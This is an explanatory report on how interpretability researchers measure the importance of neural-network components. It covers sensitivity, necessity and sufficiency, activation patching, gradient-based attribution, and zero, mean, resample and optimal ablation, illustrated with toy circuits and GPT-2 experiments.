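# Sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency: what different measures of component importance mean

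## What does it mean to say that a component matters?

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a component is any part of a model whose output an experimenter can read and replace, such as an attention head, a block of neurons, a single neuron, or a learned feature (a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks some property of the text). Researchers score components by importance to find the few that produce a particular behaviour, but the scores often disagree. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compared scores on a factual-recall task in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Three standard scores ranked the earliest block of neurons 9th, 11th and 13th of 24 components, while a score based on swapping outputs between prompts ranked it 1st.

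The four scores differ because they measure different things, not because anyone miscalculated, and the word "important" is loose enough to cover them all. This causes trouble in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers in the field want to claim that a given head produces a given behaviour, and sometimes that switching the head off would make a model safer. Whether a score supports such a claim depends on how the experimenter obtained it.

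### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then processes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block is made up of several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. The MLP block is a bank of neurons that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

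Every head and every MLP block adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream. At any depth the residual stream is simply the initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Heads within a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own contribution. Whatever a component adds stays in the total for all later components to use, unless one of them cancels it. If e is the initial vector at the last position and h₁ to hₙ are the outputs of the components there, the final total is

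r = e + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ.

The model then multiplies r by the unembedding matrix to get one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A final function converts the logits into probabilities, so a higher logit means a more likely token.

After the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the sensible next word is "Mary" and the obvious wrong one is "John". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it is positive when the model gives the right name a higher probability. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured it over 100,000 sentences of this kind and found a mean of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. On a prompt with exactly that value, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two in 99.3% of the sentences, but its probability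 averaged only 49% because other words can also follow "to". The logit difference leaves out those other words and compares only the two names.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference over the alternatives partly because it is unchanged by a component that raises "Mary" and "John" equally, perhaps after detecting that some name should come next. They also point out that it suits the architecture. Components add to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream, so a component's contribution is roughly the same whatever the others are doing. It is not exactly linear because GPT-2 small rescales the whole stream just before the unembedding (layer normalisation), so a change in one component's output slightly alters the weight of all the rest. The logit difference also rises whether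 the right answer's logit rises or the wrong answer's falls, so an edit that merely damages the model can look like an improvement if the model favoured the wrong name.

### Clean runs, corrupted runs and patching

To learn what a component contributes, experimenters usually compare the model's runs on two closely matched prompts. The clean run uses a prompt on which the model shows the behaviour, here the John and Mary prompt. The corrupted run uses one on which it does not, for example the same text with "Mary" as the giver in the second sentence, so that the right answer becomes "John". Patching means overwriting a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) in one run with its saved activation from the other, then letting the rest of the computation continue.

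Experimenters can patch in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to see what behavior is lost. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to see what behavior is restored. The two often give different results.

Raw logit differences are hard to compare across prompts, so *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) normalises them. It subtracts the corrupted run's logit difference from the patched run's, then divides by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs' values. A score of 1 means the patched run's logit difference matches the clean run's, and 0 means it matches the corrupted run's. For example, if the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the score is 0.5.

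A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. In the clean prompt, the recipient is Mary, the second name mentioned. Changing the giver to Mary makes the recipient John, the first name mentioned, so the recipient's name and position both change. Corrupting the prompt to "Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave…" changes the recipient's name but not their position. Patching a component that carries only the position will therefore have an effect under the first corruption but not the second. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version finds the components that handle language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds those that handle the landmark.

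### Three choices behind every score

A component's importance score compares two runs of a model that differ at that component. The experimenter has to choose what value replaces the component's own, what state the rest of the model is in, and which paths from the component to the output count. Papers do not always state all three choices.

The replacement value has the most variants. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists zero, an average over some set of inputs, the component's value on another input, and a constant chosen to do the least harm to the model's predictions. Zero has no special status for the model, even though it seems a natural way to represent absence. Later components may rely on a typical non-zero value, and Wang and colleagues found that overwriting with zero gave noisy results. They used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which remove the information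 that varies between sentences (which name it is) and keep what is constant (that it is a name). So "removing" a head can mean removing everything it outputs or only the part that distinguishes one prompt from another.

Components interact, so a component's measured importance depends on the state of the rest of the model. A head patched into a clean run has intact neighbours, but not in a corrupted one. The method of corruption also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda corrupted factual prompts given to GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, and then restored groups of MLP blocks. The peak effect was two to five times as high when they added random noise to the subject's vector as when they swapped in another subject.

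Readers easily forget this background when a restoration succeeds. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) patches selected heads with average values from contrasting inputs while every other component stays active. It warns that any recovery is an effect within the full model, which does not prove that the selected heads could do the job alone. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a harder test, in which the important parts must reproduce the output whichever unimportant parts are switched on with them. Switching off all the unimportant parts is only one of the backgrounds this test covers.

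A component can affect the output in two ways. It adds its own output to the final total, and it changes the input to every later component, and those components may respond. Ordinary patching lets everything downstream respond, so it measures the total effect. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, sends the changed activation along chosen connections only. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases where this helps. In one, component A affects the answer only through component B. In the other, A affects the answer directly, while B reads A and strengthens or dampens the signal. Patching A as a whole gives the same result in both cases, but patching the direct path from A to the output distinguishes them.

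These choices can change a published finding. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored the set of attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified and found that the score depended on the replacement value and on whether the experimenter overwrote whole components or single connections between them.

### Sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency

Most claims that people make with importance scores are about sensitivity, necessity or sufficiency. Below, Y is the output measure and a is a component's activation.

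Sensitivity is how fast the output changes when the activation changes very slightly. In the clean run, it is the slope ∂Y/∂a. This corresponds to adding a tiny amount to the component's activation, with everything else starting at its clean value. The slope includes effects along every path from the component to the output. It describes small changes around the current activation and may mislead about larger ones.

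A component is necessary if removing it from an intact run makes the behaviour fail, and sufficient if restoring it in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. In patching, a component is necessary if putting its corrupted activation into the clean run makes Y fall a long way, and sufficient if putting its clean activation into the corrupted run brings Y most of the way back.

Lawyers apply the "but-for" test of necessity when they ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The philosopher David Lewis made the idea precise in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out his definition. If two distinct events both happened, one depends causally on the other if and only if it would not have happened without the other. To judge what would have happened without the cause, Lewis considers the possible world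 most like ours in which the cause is missing. In that world, the past is the same until just before the cause, the smallest change that prevents the cause occurs, and events then follow the laws of nature. Patching follows this procedure closely, since earlier layers keep their values, one activation changes, and the model computes the rest as usual.

The test fails in some cases, as Lewis recognized. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing the first pull the trigger, holds back. If the first had not taken aim, the second would have fired and the dictator would have died anyway, so the death does not depend on the first assassin, even though he caused it. Lewis therefore counted as a cause anything linked to the effect by a chain of dependences. Here the death depends on the bullet in mid-flight, because the second assassin has stood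 down by then, and the bullet depends on the first assassin's aim.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has inherited the but-for test and this flaw, so its experiments systematically miss components that duplicate one another's function. Chains of dependence are not a fully reliable fix in networks. Mueller borrows an example from philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had stayed put. Similarly, a head may affect a second head that affects the answer, yet have no effect on the answer itself.

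Sufficiency needs a test of its own. The computer scientist Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, defined a probability for each notion, and the two differ in where they start. For a cause X and an effect Y that are each either true or false:

- The probability of necessity starts from cases where cause and effect are both present and removes the cause: PN = P(Y would be false if X were false, given that X and Y are true).
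- The probability of sufficiency starts from cases where both are absent and adds the cause: PS = P(Y would be true if X were true, given that X and Y are false).

Pearl interprets the probability of sufficiency (PS) as measuring the presence of an active process that can produce the effect, while the probability of necessity (PN) depends on the absence of other processes that could sustain the effect anyway. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, note that neither determines the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves an analogous result for an idealised transformer block, where patching can show that a part is sufficient even though removing it changes no decision.

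Pearl's standard illustration is a fire that breaks out after someone strikes a match. Both the match and oxygen are necessary for the fire. In a room without a fire, striking a match will very probably start one because oxygen is nearly always present, but adding oxygen will almost never start one because struck matches are rare. Pearl (2019) calculates in *Sufficient Causes* that the match's probability of sufficiency (PS) is approximately the probability that oxygen is present, and the oxygen's PS is approximately the probability of a lit match.

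He then changes the story so that a single coin flip decides whether oxygen and match are both present or both absent. Striking a match in a room picked at random now leads to fire half the time. But a room with no fire also has no oxygen, so striking a match there would do nothing, and the match's PS is zero. The chemistry is the same in both stories, and only the population of rooms differs.

Pearl's probabilities are hard to estimate for patients or fires because nobody can observe the same case both with and without the cause, and Tian and Pearl devote most of their paper to bounding them from incomplete data. These probabilities are easier to estimate for networks, because an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the edit and count how often the behaviour fails or returns across many prompts. Pearl's "true" and "false" carry over less neatly. An activation is a list of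 numbers with no built-in "absent" setting, so the experimenter still has to choose a replacement value.

### Relative to which inputs, and measured how?

Sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency all hold relative to a set of inputs, and Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching supports no claims about behaviour outside the prompts used. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of refusal, where a model declines to answer a harmful request. Suppose that overwriting the activations at one layer changes how often the model refuses. The experiment supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals). Joshi, Mueller and colleagues want authors to state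 exactly which quantity they are estimating and which kinds of intervention it covers.

A component's measured importance also depends on the output measure. A component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, as Heimersheim and Nanda observe. Zhang and Nanda compared logit difference with probability on the task with the two names, where GPT-2 small has two heads that push against the right answer. With the same corrupted prompts, patching scored by logit difference identified both heads, and patching scored by probability identified one.

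### Three small circuits

Real models are too complex for anyone to know in advance what the right score for a component is. Toy circuits avoid this problem because their whole mechanism is known. Heimersheim and Nanda use a hypothetical circuit in which components A and B feed a later component C, and only C connects to the output. C combines its inputs as either an AND gate or an OR gate. Simple addition is a useful third case.

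In all three circuits, A and B equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. C computes the output Y from A and B, and no other component writes to Y.

| Circuit | Output | What C does |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Y = AB | responds only when A and B are both on |
| OR | Y = A + B − AB | responds when at least one of them is on |
| ADD | Y = (A + B)/2 | averages them |

Y represents the rescaled logit difference, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run of every circuit. In OR, subtracting AB keeps Y from reaching 2 when both inputs are 1. The formulas also work for inputs between 0 and 1, which measures based on tiny changes require. Because A and B are both zero in the corrupted run, overwriting them with zero has the same effect as overwriting them with their corrupted activations, which is seldom true in a real model.

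Heimersheim and Nanda liken AND to components in series in a trained transformer, such as an attention head that depends on an earlier head, and OR to components in parallel, such as backup heads that can do another head's job. ADD is a simple example of how the residual stream sums contributions. We can't tell the three circuits apart from their clean and corrupted outputs alone, so we have to intervene on A, B or C.

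## What does a gradient score say about a component?

The importance scores that take the least compute use gradients. The gradient of the output Y with respect to a component's activation a is the slope ∂Y/∂a, defined above as sensitivity. If the activation is a single number and the slope is 3, raising the activation by 0.01 raises Y by about 0.03.

Most activations are lists of numbers. An attention head in GPT-2 small adds 768 numbers to the residual stream at each position, and the gradient of Y with respect to that output is another list of 768, one slope for each number. When the head's output changes slightly, the change in Y is approximately the sum of each number's change times its slope.

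Slopes take little compute to calculate because of backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks. It starts at the output and works backwards through the layers, multiplying slopes as it goes. In the AND circuit, Y rises one for one with C's output, and C's output rises with A at a rate of B, so the slope for A is 1 × B. One backward pass gives the slope of Y with respect to every activation in the model, whereas patching needs a separate run for each component. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small. For the largest models, *AtP* (2024) puts the number of parts one might want to test in the billions.

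### Attribution patching

A component's effect depends on how far its activation moves as well as on the slope. Attribution patching multiplies the two to estimate what a real patch would do. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes the method for denoising. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, saving the activations each time, and then make one backward pass from the corrupted run's output. The estimated effect of patching a component is

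(clean activation − corrupted activation) · (gradient in the corrupted run),

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. These three passes score all the components at once. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates that scoring every head at every position this way is about 30,000 times as fast as patching them one by one.

To estimate the effect of a patch, the gradient must come from the run that the patch edits, which is the clean run for noising and the corrupted run for denoising (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*).

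*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) defines the estimate and the real effect using one variable per component. At 0 the component keeps its clean activation, at 1 it has its activation from the other prompt, and in between it has a blend of the two. A real patch moves the variable from 0 to 1 and records the change in Y. The gradient score is the slope of Y at 0, so it gives the change that would follow if Y kept changing at its initial rate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the difference between the gradient score and the real effect to curvature, which is the change in the slope between 0 and 1.

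### Scores for the three circuits

In the AND, OR and ADD circuits, A's activation differs by 1 between the clean and corrupted runs, so its gradient score equals the slope of Y with respect to A. That slope is B in AND, 1 − B in OR, and 1/2 in ADD. B is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, which gives the following scores. The last row uses a method explained below.

| Score for A | AND | OR | ADD |
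|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient in the clean run (estimates noising) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Gradient in the corrupted run (estimates denoising) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

B has the same scores as A, because swapping the two leaves each formula unchanged.

The clean-run and corrupted-run scores are exact because Y is linear in A in all three circuits when B is held fixed. OR's clean-run score of 0 is a correct estimate of noising, because replacing A leaves Y at 1 while B is still 1. For both AND and OR, the two scores differ because the effect of A depends on B, which is on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

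Chen and colleagues built AND, OR and ADD circuits into a one-layer transformer with two heads and scored the heads using gradients. Clean-run gradients picked out both heads in the AND and ADD versions and neither head in the OR version. Corrupted-run gradients picked out both heads in OR and ADD and neither in AND. The same problem appears in GPT-2 small, where they used gradients to choose sets of connections that should reproduce a behaviour. Sets chosen using both gradients did this much better than equally large sets chosen using the clean-run gradient alone. They attribute this to the clean-run gradient finding none of the parallel connections in an OR, although the behaviour needs at least one of them.

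### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the slope over many points between two inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to explain a network's predictions in terms of its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. They required that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and lead to different predictions, that feature gets a non-zero score. They called this requirement "sensitivity", which is not how this report uses the word. Plain gradients fail the requirement. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1, but f is flat once x passes 1, so the slope at 2 is 0.

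For an input x and a baseline x′, the integrated-gradients score of the i-th feature is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

This is the distance the feature moves, multiplied by the output's average slope with respect to that feature along the straight line from x′ to x. All the features move together, and α is the fraction of the distance they have covered. In the three circuits, A and B both equal α along this path. The slope with respect to A is α in AND and 1 − α in OR, and both average 1/2. In ADD the slope is 1/2 throughout.

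Integrated-gradients scores always add up to the total change in the output, whereas the clean-run gradient scores of A and B add up to 2 in AND and to 0 in OR. Integrated gradients is therefore a way of sharing out credit, closely related to the Shapley value, which has its own section. Here Y changes by 1, and A and B get 1/2 each in all three circuits, so the scores don't distinguish the circuits. The score of 1/2 also doesn't match the effect of patching A alone in AND or OR, which is always 0 or 1.

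The result also depends on which components change along the path. If A goes from 0 to 1 while B stays at 1, A's average slope equals the exact effect of noising A, which is 1 in AND, 0 in OR and 1/2 in ADD. In EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), the version that Hanna and colleagues developed for language models, all the components change together. EAP-IG blends the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts in several steps, usually five, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients.

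Averaging also allows the use of some output measures that don't work with plain gradients, such as the KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's predictions are from the unedited model's. In the unedited clean run the divergence is 0, its minimum, so its slope with respect to every activation is also 0. Attribution patching with a clean-run gradient would then score every component at 0, although any patch that changed the predictions would raise the divergence. The slopes are not zero on the blended inputs. Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The circuits found with EAP-IG reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those found with plain gradients, though circuits chosen with real patches were sometimes better still.

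### When the slope and the effect differ

Suppose Y = min(1, 2A), so that Y rises with A until A reaches 1/2 and then stays at 1. If A is 1 in the clean run, its slope and gradient score are both 0, yet overwriting A with 0 reduces Y by 1, which is the whole output. The component is saturated, meaning that its activation is higher than it needs to be to have its full effect. The slope of 0 correctly predicts the effect of small edits, since A could fall by half before Y changed. The gradient in the corrupted run, where A is 0, overstates the effect, because the slope there is 2 but restoring A to 1 raises Y by only 1. The average slope between 0 and 1 is 1, so integrated gradients gives the right effect. A correction for curvature at A = 1 would not help, because the function has no curvature there.

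Nanda expects saturation in transformers when an attention weight (the share of a head's attention that goes to one token) is close to 0 or 1, or when the model is already almost certain of the next word. Layer normalisation has a similar effect. It rescales the residual stream, so making the whole stream slightly longer or shorter changes nothing afterwards, and the slope in that direction is 0. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that gradient estimates were good for patches of individual heads but poor for patches of the entire residual stream.

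A component can also have a steep slope but a small effect. Suppose Y = 10A + 0.5D, with A = 0.01, D = 2 and baselines of 0. The slope is 10 for A and 0.5 for D, but removing A lowers Y by only 0.1, while removing D lowers it by 1. Multiplying each slope by the difference between the activation and its baseline gives 0.1 for A and 1 for D, which matches the effects of removal. Both the raw slope and this product are called "gradient scores", and here they rank the two components in opposite orders.

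Raw slopes also depend on arbitrary units. If a neuron's output were ten times smaller and the weights that multiply it ten times larger, the model would make the same predictions, but the neuron's slope would be ten times as steep. Its gradient times its activation difference would stay the same. The raw slope is still the right measure if you plan to change every activation by the same small amount. For example, adding 0.01 to A raises Y by 0.1, while adding 0.01 to D raises it by 0.005.

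### Two gradient methods, two circuits

Different gradient-based methods can give very different circuits for the same behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP) on six tasks and five language models of up to 4 billion parameters. Both methods multiply an activation difference by a slope, but obtain the slope differently. EAP-IG averages ordinary slopes over blends of the two prompts. RelP takes its slope in the corrupted run, using a modified backward pass. This pass holds attention patterns and the layer-normalisation scale constant, and replaces the slope of each neuron's activation function with the ratio of the function's output to its input.

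For each prompt, Li and Subramani ranked the components by score and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components in this top 10% for at least half of the prompts. On the same prompt, EAP-IG and RelP scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Li and Subramani compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an index of 0.23, or 0.16 when the circuits were made of individual neurons. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an index of 0.56, so by this measure, changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

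The figure of 0.56 partly reflects which components score highly under EAP-IG. Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models, has 26 MLP blocks, and 24 components make up its top 10%. On an addition task, an average of 23.7 of those 24 were MLP blocks, and on the task with two names, an average of 22.2 were. Two circuits that each contain nearly every MLP block will overlap heavily whatever the tasks are. This helps explain the high overlap between tasks, but not the low overlap between the two methods.

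Some disagreement between the methods would remain even if every estimate were exact. If a model contained all three example circuits, an ordinary gradient from the corrupted run would rank A in OR first, A in ADD second and A in AND last, while integrated gradients would score them equally. RelP differs from EAP-IG in the run it uses and in how it calculates slopes, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much each difference contributes.

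### Averaging slopes over prompts

A gradient describes one input, and researchers usually average gradient scores over many prompts. Slopes of opposite sign then cancel. If A is always 1, and Y = A on half the prompts and Y = −A on the other half, the average slope is 0, although removing A changes the output by 1 on every prompt. Averaging the absolute values of the scores avoids this.

*Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) reports a direction in GPT-2 small that has almost no average slope but still affects the output. The prompts gave the colours of two people and then asked about one of them. The direction is in a middle layer and reflects how the two colours combine, whichever person the question is about. The output measure was how far the model favoured the colour of the person in the question over the other person's colour. The average slope of this measure along the direction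 was about −0.00002, and its confidence interval included zero. Shu then removed the direction and put back a version calculated from prompts with different names. This brought the measure closer to its original value than putting back a random direction of the same length or the same direction reversed.

In GPT-2 small, the advantage over a random direction was only about 0.0002 on the logit scale, compared with 0.005 and 0.009 in the newer models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The slope and the restoration test also used slightly different versions of the direction. The result is therefore weak evidence that components with near-zero slopes matter much in practice.

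Shu's mathematical argument is stronger. The output measure compares the model's answers across different questions, so if a direction shifts the answers equally whichever person the question names, those shifts cancel exactly. The slope on this measure can then be zero even if the slope on each prompt is large. Slopes can also change sign between sets of prompts. In Qwen2.5, adding the same direction at the same strength raised the measure by 0.003 on prompts whose answers were orange or purple and lowered it by 0.002 on prompts whose answers were red or blue.

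### What gradients are good for

Gradients work well for screening large numbers of components. Nanda recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses and suggests testing the highest-scoring components with real patches. In this kind of search, saturation is a more serious problem than overestimation, because an important component with a score near zero never gets tested, while an inflated score only leads to one unnecessary patch. Scoring components in both the clean and corrupted runs reduces the risk. In the example with Y = min(1, 2A), A scores 0 in the clean run but 2 in the corrupted run, and in AND and OR, A scores 0 in one run and 1 in the other.

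Comparing gradient estimates with real patches can also show how far to trust the screening. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in the estimates on GPT-2, which suggests that a few exact patches could remove most of it. The comparison has to be repeated for each model, since *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that gradient estimates tracked the effects of real patches in one robot-control model but had no significant correlation with them in another.

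Gradients also show where a small edit would have the most effect. When an activation is a list of numbers, its gradient points in the direction in which a small change raises Y fastest. This prediction holds only while the slope stays roughly constant, and the large edits that researchers use to steer a model's behaviour may go well beyond that range. Claims that a component is necessary or sufficient also depend on a full-sized change, so testing them requires a real patch unless the experimenter has checked that Y is close to linear over the whole distance.

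## What does removing a component show?

Removing a component tests whether it is necessary. The experimenter overwrites its output in the clean run and measures how far the logit difference falls. A large fall is evidence that the behaviour depends on the component. A small fall is harder to interpret, because later components may compensate for the removal (self-repair).

In the three example circuits, noising A lowers Y by 1 in AND, 0 in OR and 1/2 in ADD, which matches the predictions from the clean-run gradients. B has the same scores. C scores 1 in all three circuits because nothing else writes to Y.

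Heimersheim and Nanda give a more realistic example of the AND case, where a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads both words there raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is two random words, noising the head, the neuron or either word's vector breaks the prediction, so all four are necessary.

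*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no null value to stand for a missing output, so these scores depend on the replacement value. Changing that value also changes which claim is tested.

### Zeros and averages

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros to test whether the model can do without any signal from it. Guo and colleagues point out that zeroing a block's output has the same effect as deleting the block from the network. Anyone who plans to prune a block can therefore zero it to see how the network would perform without it.

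Zeroing a component can also put the model into a state that never occurred in training. Suppose a head adds 5 to some direction of the residual stream on ordinary prompts and 6 when a name is repeated. Training never required the later layers to handle a 0 from this head. Zeroing it on a prompt with a repeated name removes all 6, though only 1 of that signals the repetition. If the model then answers wrongly, the cause may be the missing 5, and the head will look crucial for detecting repeated names even though it mostly supplies a constant.

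Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt instead of a component, and found that an unfamiliar state can disrupt a model's internal workings. GPT-2 small has heads that copy the recipient's name in the task with two names. On clean prompts, these heads gave that name 58% of their attention on average. Replacing one name in the prompt with the other preserved this pattern, with the names' roles reversed. Adding random noise to the replaced name's vector instead left the heads' attention split between the two names, at 26% and 21%. The noise removed information and also stopped the heads from working normally. They suspect that ablations carry the same risk.

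Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over some dataset. In the example with 5 and 6, the average lies between the two, so only the information about repetition disappears. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a reference dataset and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The paper still uses zero ablation, as a deliberately harsh test of turning a group of heads off completely, and treats a large drop only as evidence of necessity under complete removal.

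Zero ablation and mean ablation differ most when a unit's average activation is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in various points of grammar, replacing their activations first with zeros and then with averages. The resulting drops in accuracy had a correlation of 0.988 or higher in five model families whose units have averages very close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero. Much circuit research uses GPT-2, so the choice of method matters a good deal for that work.

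The choice of replacement value matters less in some newer models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B that it had selected for their role in mathematics. Scores on a set of maths word problems fell by 40.6 points when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and by 36.3 when averages did, a gap smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Removing five random heads lowered scores by about 6 points. Comparing against random components is as important as the choice of replacement value. In the grammar study, mean ablation lowered performance by 7.88% for the selected units, but also by 5.82% for random units.

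A component's average output may also be one that it never produces. For example, if a head outputs +1 when the recipient's name comes first and −1 when it comes second, its average is 0. Averaging over a narrow dataset also removes less information than averaging over a broad one, because prompts in a narrow dataset have more in common.

### Activations from other inputs

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random, which avoids invented values. It tests whether the behaviour depends on the component's output coming from this prompt. But the copied activation also adds information from the other input. If a head outputs "Mary" and the experimenter replaces this with its output on a prompt about Alice, the model loses the right name and also receives a wrong one.

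Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or clash with the other components so that later activations become incoherent. Replacing a component's output with zeros or an average can also cause spoofing. Li and Janson argue that an importance measure should capture only deletion.

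Noising with a matched corrupted prompt tests only the information that differs between the two prompts. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, if only "Nobel" differs, the vector for "Peace" is identical in both runs, so noising it changes nothing. The score of 0 shows that the vector does not carry the difference, but it does not show whether the model needs "Peace".

A matched prompt is therefore the right choice for testing whether a component carries a specific piece of information, but it is also the hardest to arrange. Li and Janson note that someone has to design the pairs for each task, and that suitable pairs may not exist for broad behaviours. They also note that the replacement can still carry useful information because it shares much of its wording with the original.

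Even natural activations can combine into a state that does not occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Patching the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. They show that patching single neurons will eventually produce such a state for almost any shape of natural activations.

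Removing a component can push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs don't, the output may change, or even match the experimenter's hypothesis, for reasons unrelated to normal behaviour. Whether this is a problem depends on the claim being tested, so replacing the component's activation with one from a real prompt, instead of with zeros, reduces the risk without removing it.

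### The best constant

Li and Janson ask how well the model could possibly do without the component. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output on every prompt with the one constant a* that keeps the model's predictions closest to those of the unedited model:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the model's output on prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the distance between the two. No formula gives a*, so they start from the average and improve it by gradient descent.

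The loss under optimal ablation is never higher than under zero, mean or resample ablation. All four replace the component's output with a value that doesn't depend on the current prompt, and optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest loss. Resample ablation draws its value at random, so its loss is an average of the losses that different constants would give, and the best constant does at least as well as that average. The best constant carries no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do, so any extra loss under those methods must come from spoofing.

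The extra loss was large. On the task with two names in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of its loss under resample ablation and 33.0% of its loss under mean ablation. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most like a matched-prompt method did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. By this account, most of a typical component's loss under zero ablation was caused by the zeros themselves.

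Replacing a component with the best constant measures something unusual, as the example circuits show. Suppose the clean and corrupted prompts are equally common, so that A and B are always both on or both off. The best constant is the one that minimizes the average squared error over both prompts, while the table gives the fall in Y on the clean prompt alone.

| Replacement for A | AND | OR | ADD |
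|---|---|---|---|
| Value on the corrupted prompt (0) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average over both prompts (1/2) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Best constant | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the AND circuit, the best constant for A is 1. With A fixed at 1, Y equals B, and B is on exactly when A would have been, so the output is right on both prompts. In the same circuit, noising gives A its highest possible score. Both results are correct, because a wrong value for A can make Y wrong, but the model could do without A's information since B carries it too. If some prompts turned A off and left B on, fixing A at 1 would give wrong outputs on them, and A's score under the best constant would rise.

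The best constant can also keep anything that all the task's prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next. A component that supplied only this information would score near 0, even if the model could not produce names without it.

### How large a change is a removal?

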